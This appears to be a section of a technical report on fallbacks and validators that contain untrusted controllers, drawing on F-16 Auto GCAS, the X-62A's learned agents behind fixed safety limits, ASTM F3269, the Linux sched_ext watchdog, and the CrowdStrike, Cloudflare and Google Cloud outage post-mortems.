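Researchers chose most of the faults in the experiments described so far. Records from systems in everyday use can show how a fallback or a validator handles faults its designers didn't think of. Some of the records below concern fallbacks that take over from a pilot, a learned agent or a scheduler. Others concern updates that brought down large computer services despite earlier checks and tests. Only one of those updates involved a learned model, but a learned controller also has input lists, size limits and settings that can fail in the same way.

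### A fallback that takes over from the pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, a computer rolled the F-16 level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the rate it had been falling.

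The computer was running the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Here the pilot is the untrusted controller, and the only fallback manoeuvre is to roll upright and pull up. The decision module has a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre started now, and it starts the manoeuvre when that path would pass too close to the ground.

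A fixed minimum height would work badly because the height needed to recover depends on how the aircraft is flying. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second over flat ground, and the pull-up accelerates it at 40 m/s² at right angles to its path. It follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres and loses 293 metres of height before it levels out. If it starts upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright, it loses another 283 metres first, so the system has to act at 576 metres instead of 293, plus a margin in either case. In two rescues of unconscious pilots that Popular Science reported, the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (790 and 1,220 metres) above the ground.

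Because the system acts late, pilots can still fly low on purpose. Its first rescue came during a steep attack on a ground target, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it acted at the last possible second.

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. An earlier count by the laboratory, which included rescues confirmed up to July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The laboratory says that three quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Checking the 98% figure would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

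Before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units. By the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, the failure rate in similar conditions is probably below 1 in 550 recoveries.

Auto GCAS's rescues are good evidence that a simple fallback can work for years without any model of the controller it overrides. A different pilot may fly the aircraft each day without anyone having to verify the system again. But most pilots stay well away from the point where it would act. A network trained to win dogfights might fly close to that point much of the time, so the fallback would have to act far more often than it does for human pilots.

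### Learned agents behind limits from the 1990s

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Learned agents have flown it since December 2022. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) describes how an agent takes control:

1. The safety pilot in the rear seat flies to the planned height and speed.
2. The person in the front seat loads a simulation of the flight controls that the test needs, and the pilot engages it.
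3. The person in front selects an agent on a tablet, and the aircraft's computer loads it.
4. Someone presses a button in the cockpit, and the agent starts flying.

The X-62A changes controllers in flight, but while the agent is loading, it doesn't control the aircraft. Linux changes schedulers in a similar way. Its default scheduler runs between the old one and the new one because sched_ext can't replace one scheduler with another atomically.

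A system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, said the situation still seems to get worse at first, and then slowly improves.

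The safety trips date from the late 1990s. When the Air Force gave the aircraft new computers to run learned agents, engineers first flew tests to check that the new equipment hadn't disturbed the normal F-16 controls. The Air Force left the safety trips unchanged, which kept them separate from the learned agents, as the safety theorem requires.

Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 test flights in December 2022. Engineers switched between agents on board in minutes, and one team could revise its agents with data from a flight and fly them again within hours. Early flights revealed no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. That is a reason to keep the safety limits even for an agent that did well in simulation.

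The programme later staged dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights.

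However, the pilots' switch is separate from the automatic safety trips, so this doesn't show how often the limits stopped an agent. The flights show that a team can revise learned controllers quickly on a real aircraft without an accident, but not how much the limits, the agents and the pilots each contributed to that result.

The Air Force now uses a similar arrangement on more aircraft. By July 2026, six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base were flying with autonomy software on top of unchanged core avionics, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026). A pilot commands each take-off and can override the software. Leaving the avionics unchanged shortens certification.

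### What ASTM F3269 asks for

In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft designed this way. It broadened the standard to other aircraft in 2021. The standard concerns aircraft that contain a *complex function*, which is software, such as a learned controller, that engineers can't assure to the necessary level by conventional methods.

Under F3269, developers surround the complex function with trusted parts. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with preset limits. If the aircraft is about to exceed a limit, a switch gives control to a recovery function. There may be several recovery functions for different situations. The monitor must also receive dependable data. Developers must then give the aviation authority evidence that the trusted parts work and are reliable enough for the risk involved.

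The standard is a regulatory form of the Simplex architecture, but developers who follow it still have to work out the recoverable set by finding limits that leave the recovery function enough time and room to act. The main benefit for hot swaps is the explicit boundary between trusted and untrusted parts.

### How Linux removes a bad scheduler

The fallback for sched_ext is the kernel's default scheduler. The kernel returns all tasks to it when the sched_ext application exits, a user presses the sysrq keys, an internal error occurs, or a task has waited too long, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*.

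A watchdog in the Linux kernel's *sched_ext* detects the long waits. Vernet, who wrote the patch that added it, called such waits the most common and critical way for a loaded scheduler to misbehave. The kernel records when each task became ready to run, and the watchdog periodically looks for tasks that have waited longer than a limit, which is 30 seconds unless the scheduler sets a shorter one. A bad scheduler might also prevent the watchdog from running, so the kernel's regular clock tick checks that the watchdog is still active. In one of Vernet's examples, the kernel removed a test scheduler because a task had waited 6.478 seconds, and in another because the watchdog hadn't run for 5.001 seconds.

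A task that gets 5 milliseconds of processor time every 20 seconds receives only 0.025% of one processor, but it never reaches the 30-second limit.

Like the LinnOS guardrail, the watchdog acts only after harm has begun. This is usually acceptable because the default scheduler can take over from almost any state, and the waiting task has only been delayed.

Vernet's notes on earlier versions of the patch describe two faults in the safety mechanism. In the first, the code compared a scheduler's limit in milliseconds with a maximum in clock ticks. If the clock ticks 100 times a second, a maximum of 30 seconds is 3,000 ticks, so the kernel would have refused a limit of 5 seconds (5,000 milliseconds). At 1,000 ticks a second, the kernel would have accepted the same limit, so a test on one machine could easily miss the fault.

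The second fault was more serious and could lock up the whole machine. While removing a scheduler, the kernel waited for the watchdog to finish before making sure that tasks could still run, so the watchdog might never finish. Vernet corrected both faults during development.

A related problem remained in the code that handles a failed installation. While the kernel loads or removes a scheduler, it uses *bypass mode*, in which it schedules tasks by a simple method that doesn't depend on the loaded scheduler. If loading failed, the kernel turned bypass mode off, reported the error, and then turned bypass mode on again to remove the scheduler. During the short time that bypass mode was off, the failed scheduler could already be scheduling the thread that was about to report the error. If the scheduler stopped running that thread, the removal couldn't start.

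Tejun Heo, who maintains sched_ext, fixed this by leaving bypass mode on until the removal had finished. He didn't consider the fault critical, since the watchdog would eventually have detected the stall. But the same mistake is easy to make elsewhere. If a robot's fallback waited for the failed network to acknowledge an error before braking, the network could delay the brakes by not responding.

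### CrowdStrike validated an update against the wrong number

CrowdStrike makes security software that companies install on their computers. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike frequently sends the software new patterns to look for, without replacing the program. These updates contain rules, not learned models.

Each pattern fills in a form with a fixed number of fields. When something relevant happens in Windows, the program supplies a value for each field, and a component named the Content Interpreter compares the values with the pattern. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces how one form caused the crash:

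1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a program with a new form. The form's definition had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests used a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the program had no need to inspect the missing value, and the tests passed.
3. The first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.
4. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in field 21.
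5. The next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind, the interpreter tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's validator checked the new patterns before release and passed them because they matched a definition that allowed 21 fields. It did not check how many values the program already running on customers' machines supplied, and that number differed from the definition. A validator for a robot could fail in the same way if it compared a new network with a document that lists the sensors instead of with the program that reads them.

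CrowdStrike also didn't compare the two numbers when it built the program, and the interpreter didn't check whether an entry existed before reading it. The company had stress-tested the form with one harmless pattern, but it didn't run each later pattern through the interpreter. It released the update without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines receives a new version first. Microsoft had certified the program, but the certification tests used the patterns that were current at the time, so they couldn't catch a fault in a later one.

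The program did not automatically return to the previous patterns. It starts early when Windows boots, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and administrators often had to delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and the disruption reached hospitals and airlines. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

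CrowdStrike added a check of the number of fields at build time and another check in the interpreter before it reads an entry. The company also began testing every pattern and introduced staged rollouts that customers can control. It corrected the code to supply all 21 values, but older versions would remain in use for a while, so it also changed the validator to allow only a wildcard in field 21. Any validator for a hot swap similarly has to check an update against every version that might receive it if deployed machines run different versions.

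### Cloudflare sent a learned model too many features

Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot instead of a person, and website owners can block requests with certain scores. The model needs a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request that it uses as inputs. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network so that the model could respond to new kinds of bots. Cloudflare was therefore replacing part of the model's update set up to 288 times a day.

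Cloudflare (2025) reports that it changed its database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025. A query asked for the columns of a particular table without specifying the database. The new permissions gave the query access to a second, underlying version of the table, so it began returning duplicates. The duplicates made a file much longer, and Cloudflare sent that file to all its machines.

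The program that handles traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. It detected that the new file exceeded this limit but didn't handle the resulting error, so it stopped, and visitors saw error pages. Cloudflare says that the model used about 60 features and that the file doubled in size, but a list of 60 would have to more than triple to exceed 200.

An older version of the traffic program, still in use for some customers, kept running but gave every request a default score of zero. The scoring system already used zero to mean that a visitor was a bot, so customers whose rules blocked bots ended up blocking many real visitors.

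Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, which would normally limit the damage, but each new file went to the whole network. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one if it ran on an old part. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic. Engineers began to focus on restoring an earlier file at 13:37, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. They had to stop production of new files, insert a good one by hand and restart the traffic program. Cloudflare had an earlier file throughout, but no mechanism to fall back to it automatically. If the program had rejected the long file and kept the one it was using, as Linux does when a swap fails,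 the model would have continued with a feature list a few minutes old.

Cloudflare had not checked the file before publishing it. Its engineers had assumed that a file from their own database would be correct. At the time of the report, they planned to check such files as strictly as data from customers, add more switches for turning features off across the whole network, and review how each part of the traffic program handles errors. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

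### Google Cloud decided that a failed check should let requests through

When a customer's program sends a request to Google Cloud, a system named Service Control checks that the customer has permission and hasn't exceeded a quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check, installing it one region at a time. Part of the code was faulty, but that part would run only if a policy used the new check, and no policy did during the rollout.

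On 12 June, someone added a policy that did use it. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata republished in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the policy contained blank fields by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. When the new code reached a blank field, it tried to follow a pointer that led nowhere, and Service Control crashed. It crashed again whenever it restarted, because the policy was still there.

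Google had prepared a "red button" that could turn the new check off. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had activated the button everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions then recovered quickly. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they shared, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Service Control lacked a common precaution, which is to make each copy wait a random time before retrying and to lengthen the wait after each failure.

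The code lacked error handling for blank fields. It also lacked a feature flag, a setting that would have let Google turn the check on gradually, starting with its own projects. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault in testing. The gradual rollout of the code was a safeguard, but the new code did not run during it because the data that would trigger it was absent.

Google then decided that Service Control should *fail open*, letting requests through when one of its checks breaks. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests exceeds its quota. If the quota check breaks and the system blocks everything, it turns away 999 legitimate requests for every one it was meant to stop. Letting them all through for an hour would do much less harm.

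That reasoning applies to quotas but not to permissions, because an hour of unchecked access could expose private data. Google plans to divide Service Control into separate modules, which could let it treat the two differently. A robot's decision module should not fail open either, because a crash would then give the learned controller unrestricted control of the motors. If the module stops responding, the fallback should take over.

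A service can fail open for requests without accepting unchecked updates. When Google made its policy for requests more lenient, it also tightened its policy for updates. It promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default, and to spread global data in stages so that there is time to validate it.

### New data can trigger faults in old code

| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare | Google Cloud |
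|---|---|---|---|
| **Update that triggered the fault** | Detection patterns | List of model features | Quota policy |
| **Important missing check** | Comparison with the number of values the code supplied | Check of the file before publication | Handling of blank fields |
| **Safeguard that existed but failed** | Validator used the wrong number | Size limit stopped the program | Gradual rollout never ran the new code |
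| **Fallback** | No automatic one | Earlier file, restored by hand | Off switch, operated by hand |
| **Time to recover** | About 99% of installations within 10 days | About 3 hours for most traffic | 40 minutes to turn the check off, longer in large regions |

In each case, new data caused a failure in a program that was already running. New data can change a program's behavior as much as new code can, but companies often treat data as less risky and send it out faster. A neural network's weights are an extreme case, because they are data that determine almost everything the network does.

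A staged rollout would have limited all three failures, though it takes time. If CrowdStrike had first sent its patterns to 1% of the machines that were eventually affected, about 85,000 would have received them, and CrowdStrike would have noticed the crashes in time to protect the rest. Cloudflare's file is harder to stage because a new one arrives every five minutes, but the company could load each file on a few test machines for a minute before sending it to the others. That would have caught a fault that stopped the program immediately.

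Staging works less well against slow faults. A scheduler that gradually starves a background job might pass a one-minute test and spread everywhere before anyone noticed. The system would still need a monitor and a way to revert the update.

### The missing count of successful swaps

These incidents show that the faults are real and can have severe consequences. The companies' reports are good sources on how the failures happened, since their engineers had access to the code and crash records. But a company chooses what to publish about its own failure, and its promises are weaker evidence than its account of the cause. CrowdStrike gives dates for several completed repairs, while Google and Cloudflare mostly list changes they intend to make.

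These cases can't show how often updates fail. Outsiders know about them because they disrupted so many people, while few companies report an update that a validator rejected or a fault that affected ten machines. Three outages are also too few to show much about which kind of fault is most common. The aircraft records have a similar bias, because people count rescues more readily than unnecessary takeovers.

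Estimating a failure rate requires the total number of replacements, including the uneventful ones. A file replaced every five minutes is replaced about 105,000 times a year. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a year without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 35,000 replacements, if conditions stayed the same. At Cloudflare, the database permissions changed. The earlier files had all been generated under the old permissions, so even a perfect record would have been little help in predicting whether the first file after the change would cause a failure.
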